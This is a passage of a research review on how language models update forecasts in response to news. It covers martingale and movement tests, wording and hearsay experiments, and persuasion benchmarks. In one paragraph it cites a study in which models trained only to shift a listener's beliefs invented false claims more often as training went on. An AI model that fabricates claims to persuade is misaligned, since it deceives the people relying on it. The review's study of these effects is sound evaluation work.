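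The answer scale was also too coarse for this comparison. One step on a scale from 1 to 10 is worth about ten percentage points, yet any movement by the crowd, however small, counted as up or down. If the crowd went from 42% to 43% and the model reasonably kept its rating at 4, that counted as getting the direction wrong. The models also answered with some randomness, so a rating could move one step by chance and look like a ten-point response to the news. Yuan and colleagues report no repeat runs to check for this.

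The mean squared error can't separate overreaction from underreaction. If the crowd moves by 20 points, a model that moves by 5 and a model that moves by 35 get the same error. The team also rescaled the crowd's forecasts before comparing them with the models' answers, using this formula:

h = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = log₂(2P)

The formula converts the crowd's probability, P, into h, the figure used in the comparison. It turns 70% into 62%, 90% into 70%, and 100% into 73%. A 20-point rise from 70% to 90% therefore shrinks to 8 points, and a model that matched the crowd exactly would appear to have overreacted by 12 points. A rise from 10% to 30% is slightly stretched, to 23 points.

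Yuan and colleagues' definition of P, the probability the crowd gave to "the correct outcome", may be a worse problem. If they meant the outcome that later happened, the crowd's upward and downward revisions are swapped for every question that resolved no, unless they converted the models' answers the same way. That could help explain why four models did worse than chance. The phrase may just be loose wording, but it is worth checking the code before anyone relies on the scores.

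Some results are evidence against caution. When the models gave probabilities, they often revised them while the crowd's stayed still, and did so more often when they had seen more headlines. The best evidence for caution is that the models often answered "still" to the direct question, but those answers involve no probabilities.

To compare the size of the revisions directly, a tester could plot the model's revisions against the crowd's and measure the slope of the best-fitting line. *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?* (2026) uses this method to compare live prediction market prices with a benchmark probability. A slope of 1 means prices move one for one with the benchmark, a lower slope means underreaction, and a higher slope means overreaction. If the benchmark were a crowd, the tester would have to show the model nearly everything the crowd knew. If half the variance in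 the crowd's revisions came from unrelated news that the model never saw, a model that responded perfectly to the rest would have a slope of only 0.5.

### Caution when markets are nearly certain

Prophet Arena, a benchmark that uses live prediction markets, offers some evidence about larger models. Each model gets the same search results and current market prices, then gives its own probabilities. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, compared these probabilities with the prices on a sample of 100 events, looking only at markets that resolved yes. The models mostly gave lower probabilities than the market. Llama 4 Scout rarely gave a probability near 100% even when the market price was that high, while GPT-5 and Grok 4 stayed closer to the price. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes gave slightly higher probabilities than the market when the price was around 50% to 60%, but it too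 gave lower ones when the price was near 100%.

The choice of markets makes this caution look worse than it was. If events priced at 95% happen 95% of the time, one in twenty doesn't happen, and in those cases the cautious model's forecast was closer to the truth. Yang and colleagues left all of those cases out of this comparison. Also, when the price is near 100%, a model that is inaccurate rather than cautious can miss by a lot only by forecasting too low.

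Across all 1,367 events, the models' caution doesn't seem to have made their probabilities less reliable. GPT-5 had a calibration error of 0.042, compared with 0.069 for the market. Calibration error is the average gap between the probabilities given and how often the events happened.

These are also final estimates, not revisions, so they don't show how a model reached them. Still, they resemble what Augenblick and colleagues found when people underreacted to strong evidence. On the curve from their card experiment, a person who starts at 50% and should move to 97% stops at about 91%. Models that stop short of certainty may be underreacting in the same way.

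Yang and colleagues also found that several leading models were more accurate than the market long before an event, but that the market overtook them as the event approached. They attribute this to markets absorbing breaking news faster. About 76% of the events were sports events, and some markets stay open during play, so traders can watch the match while the model has only a set of search results. If a model doesn't respond to a goal, it may be because the search results didn't mention it, not because the model underreacts to news.

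### Comparisons with people reading headlines and arguments

Two studies from 2026 compared models with people who had read the same material. Neither collected forecasts, but both measured how strongly the models and people responded to the material, which EvolveCast did not measure directly.

Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, used data from 522 people who rated how accurate political headlines seemed on a scale from 0 to 10. Some saw only the headline, and others also saw a label with an AI system's verdict, such as "Inaccurate" or "Somewhat Accurate". The researchers gave three models a description of each participant and the same headlines and labels. They calculated how far the labels moved the average rating for each combination of headline, label and political group.

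GPT-5.2's shifts correlated with the human ones at 0.861 and were about the right size. Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) had a correlation of 0.851, but its shifts were too small. A version of Llama with 3 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.716 and reacted far too strongly overall. After allowing for political affiliation, the labels explained about 17% of the variation in the Llama model's ratings, compared with 0.3% for people.

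A high correlation is therefore weak evidence that a model reacts by the right amount. The two small models also erred in opposite directions, so it would be risky to generalise from EvolveCast's six models to small models in general, let alone to large ones.

Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, studied arguments instead of labels. They asked 391 people in the UK to rate their opinion of each of three topics (universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs) on a five-point scale, before and after reading three comments about it from the Reddit forum Change My View. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, each simulated every participant, starting from that person's real first opinion.

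All six models changed their answers more often than people did, but usually by smaller steps. Many people did not change their answers at all. The models also agreed too much about which comments were convincing, whereas one person might rank a comment first and another might rank it last. Five of the six models showed no overall bias towards one side, but their predictions of a person's final opinion were off by 0.64 to 0.82 of a step on average.

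Pohl and colleagues told the models to imitate particular people, so the results partly measure how well the models reproduce human stubbornness. A model asked for its own forecast might behave differently.

### Tests of stronger models

The nearest equivalent for strong models is *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026), which replayed the news from January to March 2026 day by day. The models could search the articles published so far and revise their forecasts on 330 questions at any point. For a few events that also had markets on Polymarket, a prediction market, the researchers plotted GPT 5.5's estimates beside the market prices.

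The model's revisions to its forecast of who would become prime minister of Nepal followed the market's a little late. Goel and colleagues attribute the delay partly to the model's news archive, which had no social media posts. They read the model's reasons for these revisions and found them appropriate. The model was ahead of the market on the Super Bowl and the Portuguese run-off election, but did much worse on the Grammys and a British by-election. A handful of markets is too few to tell whether its revisions were generally the right size.

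Their other experiments suggest that strong models can get stuck on an early estimate. When the researchers started five models from the poor first forecasts of the weakest one, none recovered enough to match the score for making no forecast, including GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which had both beaten that score from their own starting points.

GPT 5.5 got 24.8% of the answers right when it revised its forecasts as the news came in, and 31.2% when it forecast each question afresh a day before resolution. When forecasting afresh, the model also had the advantage of concentrating on one question at a time. Some models needed a reminder to revise at all. In early runs, the DeepSeek and Qwen models submitted forecasts on the first day and then advanced the date without updating them, so an unchanged estimate may mean only that the model never went back to the question.

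Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast-Dojo*, had 12 models forecast 230 events at several fixed dates, starting afresh each time. With access to the news, their average Brier score improved from 0.670 in the first third of an event's life to 0.606 in the last third. Without the news, the scores stayed flat. Many of the questions had several possible answers, so the scores are on a different scale from those for yes/no questions. All 12 models did worse than the market. The biggest improvements came when the models had noted more new evidence, so their revisions were useful on average, though they could still have been too large or too small.

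A model can also lag behind the market because it never found the news. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) saved search results from four services every two days for 150 open questions, then gave the same results to several models after the events. In the cases where a model was furthest behind the market, missed public information accounted for nearly three times as much of the gap as misreading did.

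Saving the results in advance also keeps them from revealing the outcome, which can happen when researchers search for old news later, as Yuan and colleagues did. When Tao and colleagues repeated their searches after the outcomes were known, the results all but revealed the answer for up to 92% of the questions, even with date filters.

None of these studies repeats EvolveCast's comparison using the leading models of late 2026, and nobody else seems to have published one. Such a study would need to use single news items, repeat runs to measure the noise, and compare the size of each revision with the crowd's. Most of the material is already in the ForecastGym archive, which contains dated search results for questions that also had market prices.

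## Checking whether a model's revisions could have been predicted

Yuan and colleagues concluded that models revise too cautiously by comparing the models' revisions with a crowd's. Other tests don't need a correct revision for each news item, because a sound forecaster's next revision is zero on average, given what the forecaster already knows. For example, someone who says 70% today and expects to say 75% tomorrow should say 75% today.

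Take again the company with a 20% chance of filing for a listing this quarter. The overall chance that the newspaper reports the hiring of banks is 0.2 × 0.62 + 0.8 × 0.34 = 0.396. The story would raise the estimate to 31.3%, and silence would lower it to 12.6%. The average of the two, weighted by how likely each is, equals the estimate the forecaster started with:

0.396 × 31.3% + 0.604 × 12.6% = 20%

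This works for any kind of news. Multiplying the chance of a news item by the estimate after it gives the chance that the item appears and the event happens. Adding these products over every item that could appear gives the chance that the event happens, which is today's estimate. Mathematicians call this the martingale property.

The property concerns the average revision, not the most likely one. In the example, the estimate will probably fall, but the possible rise is larger (11 points against 7). An estimate can therefore slip a little day after day as a deadline approaches and still be sound, provided that occasional large rises make up for the slips. The size of a revision can also be predictable. For example, forecasters can expect estimates to move sharply on the day of a court ruling without knowing in which direction.

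### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the property into a regression:

revision = β₀ + β₁ × (estimate before the revision) + error

The slope, β₁, is the score. A sound forecaster's score is zero apart from chance. If the score is positive, high estimates tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, which He and colleagues call entrenchment. With a score of 0.1, a model's revision to an estimate of 80% is on average 6 points higher than its revision to an estimate of 20%. A negative score means estimates tend to move back towards the middle, as they would if the model had overreacted earlier. A model whose first guesses were too extreme would also get a negative score, even if it handled later news correctly.

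The team tested six models on three tasks: forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, opinions from Change My View, and decisions on whether a conference should accept a research paper. The models either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. GPT-4o then read the reasoning and judged what probability it expressed at each step. Some runs included an instruction to be critical of one's own opinion, and others an instruction to argue only for one's existing belief. These are the scores for step-by-step reasoning on the forecasting questions:

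| Model | No instruction | Told to be self-critical | Told to argue one side |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.002 | 0.016 | 0.090 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.021 | 0.012 | 0.045 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.034 | 0.035 | 0.076 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.076 | 0.007 | 0.034 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.035 | 0.013 | 0.074 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.018 | 0.028 | 0.052 |

All 18 scores are positive, and 15 are statistically significant. The exceptions are the three smallest scores outside DeepSeek R1's row. The scores are small. At the average of 0.037, the gap between a question that starts at 80% and one that starts at 20% widens by about 2 percentage points with each step of reasoning, although this can add up over a long chain. The averages were higher for paper decisions (0.086) and opinions (0.103). The study's abstract lists forecasting among the areas more prone to entrenchment, but forecasting was the least affected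 in its results. When the models debated a copy of themselves about the forecasting questions, none of the scores differed significantly from zero.

Set-ups with scores further from zero also had worse Brier scores, though the forecasts were poor overall. On the fitted line for step-by-step forecasting, a model with a score of zero would do only slightly better than answering 50% every time, and one with a score of 0.04 would do slightly worse.

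The judging method may have produced some of the entrenchment. GPT-4o received the whole chain of reasoning at once and filled in a probability for every step, though it was told to consider only the steps up to that point. If the conclusion still influenced how it rated the early steps, those ratings would lean towards the final answer, and the score would be positive even for a sound reasoner. GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with those of two people on about 20 problems each (correlations of 0.88 and 0.72), but the people did the task the same way, so they could have had the same bias.

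More importantly for news, the models received no new information between steps. He and colleagues tested only how models respond to their own reasoning and left outside evidence to future work.

Models can also make predictable revisions just because someone asks them again. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a small Llama model answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly while it could see its earlier answers. Its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. A tester whose forecaster keeps notes should include a run with no news to see how much of any drift comes from repetition.

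### Comparing movement with uncertainty

In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) used the same property to derive a test that compares an estimate's movement with the fall in its uncertainty. Researchers have since run the test on betting prices and tournament forecasts. Movement is the sum of the squared revisions. The uncertainty of an estimate p is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%.

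The proof that the two match on average for a sound forecaster takes one line of algebra. If an estimate goes from p to q, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is:

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

A sound forecaster's q equals p on average, so the right-hand side averages zero. It is positive when an estimate above 50% falls or one below 50% rises, so too much movement means that estimates tend to return towards 50%. A revision that starts at exactly 50% always contributes zero, however wrong it is, so the test can detect the error only through later revisions.

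Suppose a forecaster's estimates go from 50% to 80%, 40% and 90%, and the question then resolves yes, which counts as 100%. The squared revisions are 0.09, 0.16, 0.25 and 0.01, so the movement is 0.51. The uncertainty started at 0.25 and fell to zero. The forecaster moved about twice as much as a sound one would on average, but this doesn't show that anything went wrong, because the news may have been that dramatic.

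Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two tosses of a fair coin. The chance of two heads starts at 25%. If the first toss is heads, the chance rises to 50% and the second toss takes it to 100% or zero, for a total movement of 0.3125. If the first toss is tails, the chance drops to zero, for a movement of 0.0625. The average of the two movements equals the starting uncertainty of 0.1875, though neither does on its own. For a single question that starts at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin prove that a sound forecaster's movement exceeds about 2.07 at most 5% of the time, and their simulations suggest that the true limit is nearer 1.31. A movement of 0.51 is well below both limits. Very small movement on one question can't count against a forecaster, because good news sometimes arrives in small steps.

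The averages become informative over many questions. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to about 593,000 estimates by 3,408 people in a geopolitical forecasting tournament, and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved about 5% too much, while a computer program's estimates of baseball teams' chances during play moved about 7% too little.

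Detecting a small bias still takes many questions. In their simulations of a forecaster who gave every signal somewhat too much weight, the test detected the problem 23% of the time with 30 questions and 62% of the time with 100.

The test can also find errors that calibration misses. For example, a forecaster might forget everything except the latest article, so that its estimates jump between 25% and 75% as the articles disagree. If events happen 25% of the time after the lower estimate and 75% of the time after the higher one, the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. But each jump adds 0.25 to the movement and leaves the uncertainty unchanged. A language model given only the latest headline has the same problem because it wasn't shown the earlier news, so a tester should run these checks only on models that can still see that news.

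### How empty wording affects the totals

Suppose the evidence supports 70% and a vivid but uninformative article pushes a model to 80%. If a dry report brings the model back to 70% the next day, the detour adds 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 to the movement and takes nothing off the uncertainty. If no more news arrives, the outcome has to do the correcting. The expected movement is then:

0.1² + 0.7 × 0.2² + 0.3 × 0.8² = 0.23

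This is again 0.02 more than the starting uncertainty of 0.21. A push of size d adds 2d² on average, whether it is up or down and whether it is corrected early or late. Revisions caused by empty wording must tend to reverse, because nothing has changed to support the new estimate.

Five such ten-point pushes during one question, each undone before the next, would add 0.1 to the movement and raise it by almost half. A single ten-point push on one question in ten would raise the average movement by only about 1% and would hardly change the Brier score.

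Other errors can hide the effect. Suppose a model at 50% should go to 90% on strong evidence but stops at 70%. Its expected movement by resolution is 0.04 + 0.9 × 0.3² + 0.1 × 0.7² = 0.17, which is 0.08 below its starting uncertainty of 0.25. This shortfall offsets the extra movement from four ten-point pushes, so a model that underreacts to facts and overreacts to tone could easily pass the test.

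A forecaster who ignores the news altogether could also pass this test. Suppose 15% of a certain kind of event happen, and the forecaster answers 15% until each question resolves. The forecast then moves only at resolution, and the squared change averages 0.15 × 0.85² + 0.85 × 0.15² = 0.1275. This equals the starting uncertainty, 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275, so the forecaster passes. A tester therefore needs to check accuracy as well. This forecaster's Brier score is also 0.1275, and a forecaster who made good use of the news would beat it.

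Augenblick and Rabin's own comparison of methods favours a simpler check when the effect of wording wears off by the next article. This check tests whether upward revisions tend to be followed by downward ones. A sound forecaster's successive revisions are uncorrelated, so a tendency to reverse the previous revision, especially after vivid articles, would be a warning sign.

### Noisy estimates and the biochemistry study

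Random variation in a model's answers makes this check harder because it looks just like overreaction. If an estimate comes out too high by chance, the revision leading to it is too large and the next revision tends to reverse it. For Lu and Zhang's small forecaster, whose repeat runs differed by 6 points on average, noise alone would add about 0.0056 of movement per revision. Over ten revisions that comes to 0.056, or 22% of the uncertainty in a question that starts at 50%. So a sound but noisy model would appear to overreact as much as the people in the tournament did.

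*LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this problem when applying both tests to five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model had ten rounds to find the best combination of laboratory options, such as the ligand, solvent and temperature for a chemical reaction. After every round, it received the measured results of the combinations it had chosen. GPT-5-mini read the model's reasoning and estimated how likely the model thought each option was to be in the best combination.

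To correct the movement test, the team measured how strongly successive revisions cancelled each other out and subtracted the corresponding amount. To correct the Martingale Score, they used the estimate from one round earlier, because its noise doesn't affect the next revision. They checked both corrections on a simulated agent that followed Bayes' rule exactly but reported its estimates with noise:

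| Measure (zero is sound) | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Martingale Score | −0.035 | 0.002 |
| Excess movement per step | 0.024 | −0.001 |

Without the corrections, both tests would have indicated that a perfectly rational agent overreacted. With them, the simulated agent passed, but all five language models still overreacted on all six datasets in the analysis, whether or not the prompt named the chemicals. The estimates moved about three times as much after the first results as in later rounds.

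Some of what Akke and colleagues call overreaction in that first jump could be the models correcting a bad first guess. Before seeing any results, the models had only their general knowledge of chemistry. If that knowledge made them overconfident, a correct response to the data would also have moved their estimates back towards the middle.

Noise pushes the Martingale Score down, so the positive scores that He and colleagues found may understate entrenchment, unless the judging method inflated them. Akke and colleagues suggest that models entrench their views when they only reason, and overreact when data arrives. That would fit both studies, but neither gave the models any news, and laboratory measurements have no tone that could sway a model.

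These corrections can hide the effect of rhetoric. If a vivid article pushes an estimate up and the next article brings it back down, the two revisions cancel just as noise does, so the movement correction subtracts them. The corrected Martingale Score also misses the push because it uses an estimate from before the vivid article. A safer test runs the forecaster twice on the same sequence of articles, then takes the revision after the vivid article from one run and the following revision from the other. The two runs have separate noise, so any remaining tendency to reverse must have a cause other than noise.

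### Comparing revisions with later errors

Once the outcomes are known, a tester can also check whether a model's revisions predict its errors:

outcome − new estimate = a + b × (new estimate − old estimate)

Suppose news should move a forecaster from 20% to 31%. If the forecaster goes to 43%, the revision is +23 points and the error averages −12, so the two have opposite signs. If the forecaster stops at 25%, the revision is +5 and the error averages +6. A positive slope, b, therefore indicates underreaction, and a negative slope indicates overreaction. *Surveying Generative AI's Economic Expectations* (2023) interprets the slope the same way for economic forecasts. In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) found negative slopes when a language model extended series of numbers, and further training mostly removed them.

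The slope could be near zero even if a language model overreacted to weak news and underreacted to strong news, as people did in the card experiment. In company sales forecasts, *Expectations Formation with Fat-tailed Processes* (2022) reports underreaction in small and moderate revisions but a different pattern in large ones. Plotting the model's errors against its revisions would reveal such differences. Noise is a problem here too, since an estimate that is too high by chance produces both a positive revision and a negative error.

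### The trading study

Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, used a related regression to ask whether models can tell when a share price has reacted too much or too little to the news. They tested "decision models", language models that answer set questions with probabilities instead of writing text. The main one, Laya-Fin, was an open model they had trained further on financial news. They fixed their hypotheses before analysing any data, and looked at the outcomes for January to July 2026 only after freezing the analysis plan.

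After each day's close, a model read the day's news about a company in the S&P 500, without the company's name or any mention of price moves. It then estimated how far the news should move the share price. The team used that estimate and the day's actual price move to predict the move over the following week:

next week's move = a + b × (move the news justifies) + c × (the day's actual move)

If the models could separate lasting price moves from passing ones, b would be positive, because moves that the news supports should last, and c would be negative, because other moves should fade. Across 17,188 cases, Laya-Fin's b was −0.044 (p = 0.62) and its c was −0.015 (p = 0.11), so the test did not support the idea that it can tell them apart. A commercial model, d1-ultra, did no better, with a b of −0.076. When d1-ultra judged that a price had reacted too little to the news, the price did not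 catch up over the next 20 trading days.

The result is weak evidence about how well the models read. The standard error on Laya-Fin's b was 0.149, so a modest positive effect is still possible. If traders had already taken account of everything in the news by the close, even a perfect reader would have had nothing left to predict. The d1-ultra model may have known some of the outcomes, since it came out after the test period and picked the right company from four candidates 74% of the time without seeing the names. But that knowledge should have helped, so it is unlikely to explain the failure.

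In an exploratory analysis, Dehkordi and colleagues compared the models' forecasts from before the market opened with forecasts made at 10:00, after the models had received data on the first half-hour of trading. Laya-Fin's revisions had a slight negative correlation with the price move over the rest of the day (−0.036, t = −2.3), which may mean it overreacted to the early trading. The team calls this weak evidence because they looked at many such statistics, and they have registered a new test of it on later news.

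The study also used d1-ultra to rate how promotional or sensational the coverage was. Price moves that came with sensational coverage were not significantly more likely to reverse than others (p = 0.71). This suggests that traders didn't overreact to the tone, but it doesn't show whether the model did.

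## Keeping the facts and changing the wording

Regressions on a model's past revisions can show that it overreacted, but not whether the facts or the tone caused the overreaction. In real news the two usually change together, because reporters describe alarming events in alarming language. A tester can separate them by writing several versions of an article, changing only the facts or only the tone each time.

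### The four-version test

The simplest design uses one question and four articles, which contain either a weak or a strong fact in either plain or persuasive wording. Take again the company with a 20% chance of filing for a stock market listing this quarter. The strong fact is that it has hired banks, which has a likelihood ratio of 3. The weak fact is that it has advertised for an investor relations manager. If it would do that 50% of the time when a filing is coming and 40% of the time when it isn't, the ratio is 1.25. The model reads one version per call. Suppose it gives these average estimates, which are invented for illustration:

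| | Plain wording | Persuasive wording |
|---|---|---|
| Weak fact | 24% | 33% |
| Strong fact | 43% | 48% |

Replacing the weak fact with the strong one adds 19 points in plain wording and 15 in persuasive wording, an average of 17. Persuasive wording adds 9 points when the fact is weak and 5 when it is strong, an average of 7.

Bayes' rule gives 24% and 43% for these two facts, so this model updates by exactly the right amount on plain articles and by too much on persuasive ones. With real news, the tester wouldn't know the ratios and couldn't tell whether 17 points was right, but the 7 points would still count against the model.

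The rows differ in a way the average doesn't show. After the persuasive article about the advertisement, the model behaves as if the ratio were 1.97 instead of 1.25. For the banks, it behaves as if it were 3.7 instead of 3. The advertisement error is larger in relative terms and more worrying, because someone trying to mislead a forecaster will usually have only weak facts.

A 7-point effect is easy to confuse with noise. With a model as noisy as Lu and Zhang's small forecaster, running each version once would measure the wording effect with a standard error of about 5 points. Reducing that error to 1 point would take 28 runs of each version. Spreading the runs over many questions is better than repeating one question, because a result from one question may depend on a single phrase that happened to sway the model.

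Persuasive rewrites also tend to be longer, so the tester needs a plain version of the same length. It helps to add a version that argues just as persuasively that the company won't file. If both persuasive versions raise the estimate, the model is probably reacting to the attention the topic receives rather than to the persuasion.

### Checking that a rewrite adds no facts

A writer who wants to make the hiring of banks sound more impressive might write that the company "has finally hired top banks". But "finally" implies that the hiring was overdue, and "top" says that the banks are among the best. Both could be evidence, in which case the test would count a response to evidence as a response to rhetoric.

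A tester who needs hundreds of rewrites will probably use a language model to write them, which makes invented facts more likely. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes models trained with a reward only for shifting a listener's belief. In one set of tests with stubborn listeners, the models invented about one claim per game at the start of training and more than six after 100 training steps. The starting figure suggests that a model without this training will also sometimes invent claims.

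To catch added or dropped claims, the tester can list every claim in each version, including implied ones, and compare the lists. Dropping a caveat changes the evidence as much as adding a boast does. Two groups of readers, each shown only one version, can then answer the same factual questions, such as how well known the banks are. If the groups answer differently, the rewrite has probably changed the facts.

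Wording can be evidence, so a reviewer should also judge whether a journalist would be more likely to write one version if the filing were coming. The tester should finish all these checks before looking at the model's estimates, so that they don't discard only the rewrites that gave unwelcome results.

### Facts and hearsay

Changing only the words that introduce a fact avoids most of these problems. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) did this with everyday scenes. Each item had a short description, a statement about it, and a new fact written to make the statement more or less likely. For example, wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain, but less strongly once we learn of a water-splashing festival nearby. The prompt introduced the fact with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". In separate calls, the models estimated the probability of the statement with and without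 the fact.

Jhang tested 15 configurations, from small open models to GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each one's forecasts moved in the right direction on average, by 16 to 29 points. The wording "someone said that" reduced the movement by 2 to 9 points in 13 of them. The exceptions were gpt-oss-120b, whose 0.9-point reduction could be chance, and a small Qwen model, whose forecasts moved slightly further with that wording.

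Some discount is right, because an unnamed person may be wrong. Across the 13 configurations, the discount was between 11% and 37% of the movement. In the earlier example about the banks, the risk that a newspaper story was false cut the correct revision by about half, but people may well be more reliable than that when they describe everyday scenes. The items record only the direction in which each fact should move the estimate, so we can't tell from them whether the discount, or the original movement, was the right size.

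The hearsay wording also led to more revisions in the wrong direction. GPT-6.1 Sol revised its forecast the wrong way on 9.2% of the facts when the prompt stated them directly and on 11.7% when the prompt attributed them to someone. For OLMo 2, a model with 7 billion parameters, the rate rose from 16.3% to 22.1%. A forecaster that doubts the speaker should make a smaller revision in the same direction.

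Noise could explain part of this increase. When a model changes its estimates less on average, the same random variation reverses the direction of more of those changes, and OLMo 2's answers to identical prompts differed by 7.7 points on average. But some reversals look too large to be noise. In an item about college football players, the new information was that all the players were 10 years old. A Gemma model lowered its estimate from 80% to 0% when the prompt stated this as a fact, but raised it to 100% when the prompt said that someone had said it. If the model had just disbelieved the remark, its estimate would have stayed at 80%. Jhang suggests that models may have learned that people write "someone said" when they doubt the claim themselves.

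GPT-6.1 Sol also discounted hearsay unevenly. Hearsay wording cut its response to facts against the statement by a third, from 24.7 points to 16.5, but cut its response to facts in favour by only a tenth, from 25.9 to 23.3. The forecasts of a model that did this would drift upwards if it read equal amounts of hearsay for and against a statement. OLMo 2 showed the opposite pattern. Jhang noticed this difference between the models only after seeing the results, so it needs to be tested again.

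### Nineteen ways to state a false fact

*It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Wastl and colleagues, 2026) compares many more kinds of wording. Its benchmark, EoBench, states each of 3,462 false claims, such as that London is the capital of France, in 19 ways. After reading a version of that claim, the model answers whether Paris is the capital and whether London is. It counts as persuaded only if it says no to Paris and yes to London.

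The team tested 18 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 30 billion parameters. For each model, they used only claims that it could correct when asked without the statement. They left two models out of the analysis because those models could correct too few claims.

On average across the other 16 models, six kinds of wording ranked as more persuasive than chance would explain: speaking as if to a child, telling the model to remember something, formal language, appeals to authority, suppositions and emotional appeals. Counterfactuals, hedged statements, questions and reports of what somebody believes ranked as less persuasive.

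Part of this ranking is reasonable, since hedges and authorities can be evidence. The effects of formal and emotional language are harder to defend, because such language adds nothing to the claim. The result for suppositions suggests that the test measures cooperation as well as belief, since a model that reads "Suppose London is the capital of France" and answers accordingly may just be following the instruction. The rankings show which wordings worked better, but not by how much.

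Larger Llama and Gemma models accepted fewer of the false claims, while the instruction-tuned Qwen models accepted many at every size. Instruction tuning is extra training that turns a model that only continues text into one that follows requests. It generally made models harder to persuade, but the tuned 8-billion-parameter Qwen model accepted false claims 18.1 percentage points more often than the untuned version.

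In several model families, the larger models accepted fewer false claims, but which ones they accepted depended more on the wording. Du and colleagues speculate that larger models accept fewer because they have stored more knowledge. If so, this advantage may not carry over to forecasting, since no model has stored the outcome of an event that hasn't happened yet.

### Persuasion in conversation

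A single sentence leaves little room for argument, but changing a model's answer may not take a long argument. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Belief?*, tried to talk six models out of their answers on general facts, medical questions and social bias over several messages. Of the answers that the smallest model, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, changed, 82.5% changed after the first message.

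The researchers also asked models to state their confidence, expecting this to make them more careful, but it made them give in sooner. Forecasters always have to give a number, so this result is worth testing on forecasting questions, though confidence in an answer isn't quite the same as the probability of an event. The six models, which included GPT-4o-mini, were also fairly old.

A model should change its answer when the other side is right, so *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) tests persuasion in both directions. GPT-4o first answered 55.9% of a set of exam questions correctly. Three rounds of persuasion towards the right answers raised its accuracy to 93.5%, while three rounds towards wrong answers lowered it to 27.3%. It gave up 85% of its initially wrong answers, but also 51% of its initially right ones.

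Persuasion towards the truth succeeded more often than persuasion away from it, so GPT-4o had some ability to tell good arguments from bad. The gap may exaggerate that ability, because the model was probably more confident in the answers it already had right. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer models may do better, but they also need to be tested in both directions, because a model that never changed its answers would get a perfect score on a test that only tried to mislead it.

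In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), six persuaders tried to change the beliefs of simulated people on 27 debate topics. Five were strong models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, and the sixth used a naive strategy with trivial arguments. When language models played the listeners, the naive persuader came first in one set-up and second in the other. The naive persuader came last when the listener was a Bayesian network, a program that combines probabilities by explicit rules.

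This is a bad sign for any forecaster that reads opinion columns, though the models were role-playing as people and might have been imitating human gullibility. A tester could instead ask for the model's own estimate and include a column that argues for a filing without giving a reason.

### Arguments from both sides

Many forecasting systems, including the one Halawi and colleagues built, have a model weigh arguments for yes against arguments for no. A court does much the same. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) measured how much the quality of the advocate affects the verdict. They chose 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the real judges had disagreed. Four models wrote arguments for each side, and 20 model configurations acted as judges in 24,000 trials.

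The researchers assigned the advocates to the two sides at random, so each advocate would win about half the time if the quality of the argument made no difference. The stronger advocate in a pair won 58% to 71% of the time on average, depending on the judge. The strongest advocates beat the weakest 63% to over 90% of the time.

The lower averages are less impressive than they look. Each judge saw about 100 trials per pair of advocates in each condition, and the advocate with more wins counts as the stronger. A judge that chose at random would therefore appear to favour the stronger advocate 54% of the time.

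Suttle and Lillis also tested whether judges responded to the points an advocate made or to the way it made them. In one condition, the advocates saw only the facts and the legal question. In the other, they also saw a summary of the arguments from the real case. If strong advocates won because they thought of better points, giving everyone the same points should have narrowed the gap. But the gap hardly changed, and for the six configurations based on large commercial models, the stronger advocate won about 61% of the time in both conditions.

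Presentation seems to explain much of the advantage, but presentation here includes logical structure as well as style, and a judge has good reason to prefer an argument whose steps fit together. The weaker advocates may also have left good points unused even when they had the summary, or the summary may have contained little that was new to them. Isolating style would have required the advocates to make the same points in the same order.

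GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning was among the weakest judges, and the advocates influenced it the least. Suttle and Lillis warn that a judge can seem independent because it can't tell a strong argument from a weak one, and their follow-up tests suggest that this was true of some models. Likewise, in the four-version test, a small effect of wording is a good sign only if the evidence has a large effect.

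### Tests with earnings news

These experiments used settled facts, everyday scenes, debate topics and court cases. The published test closest to forecasting is in *Momentum, Commentary Tone, and Earnings Surprise in LLM Financial Forecasts* (Khaybullina, 2026). Six small open models read invented company announcements and predicted whether the share price would react positively or negatively the next day.

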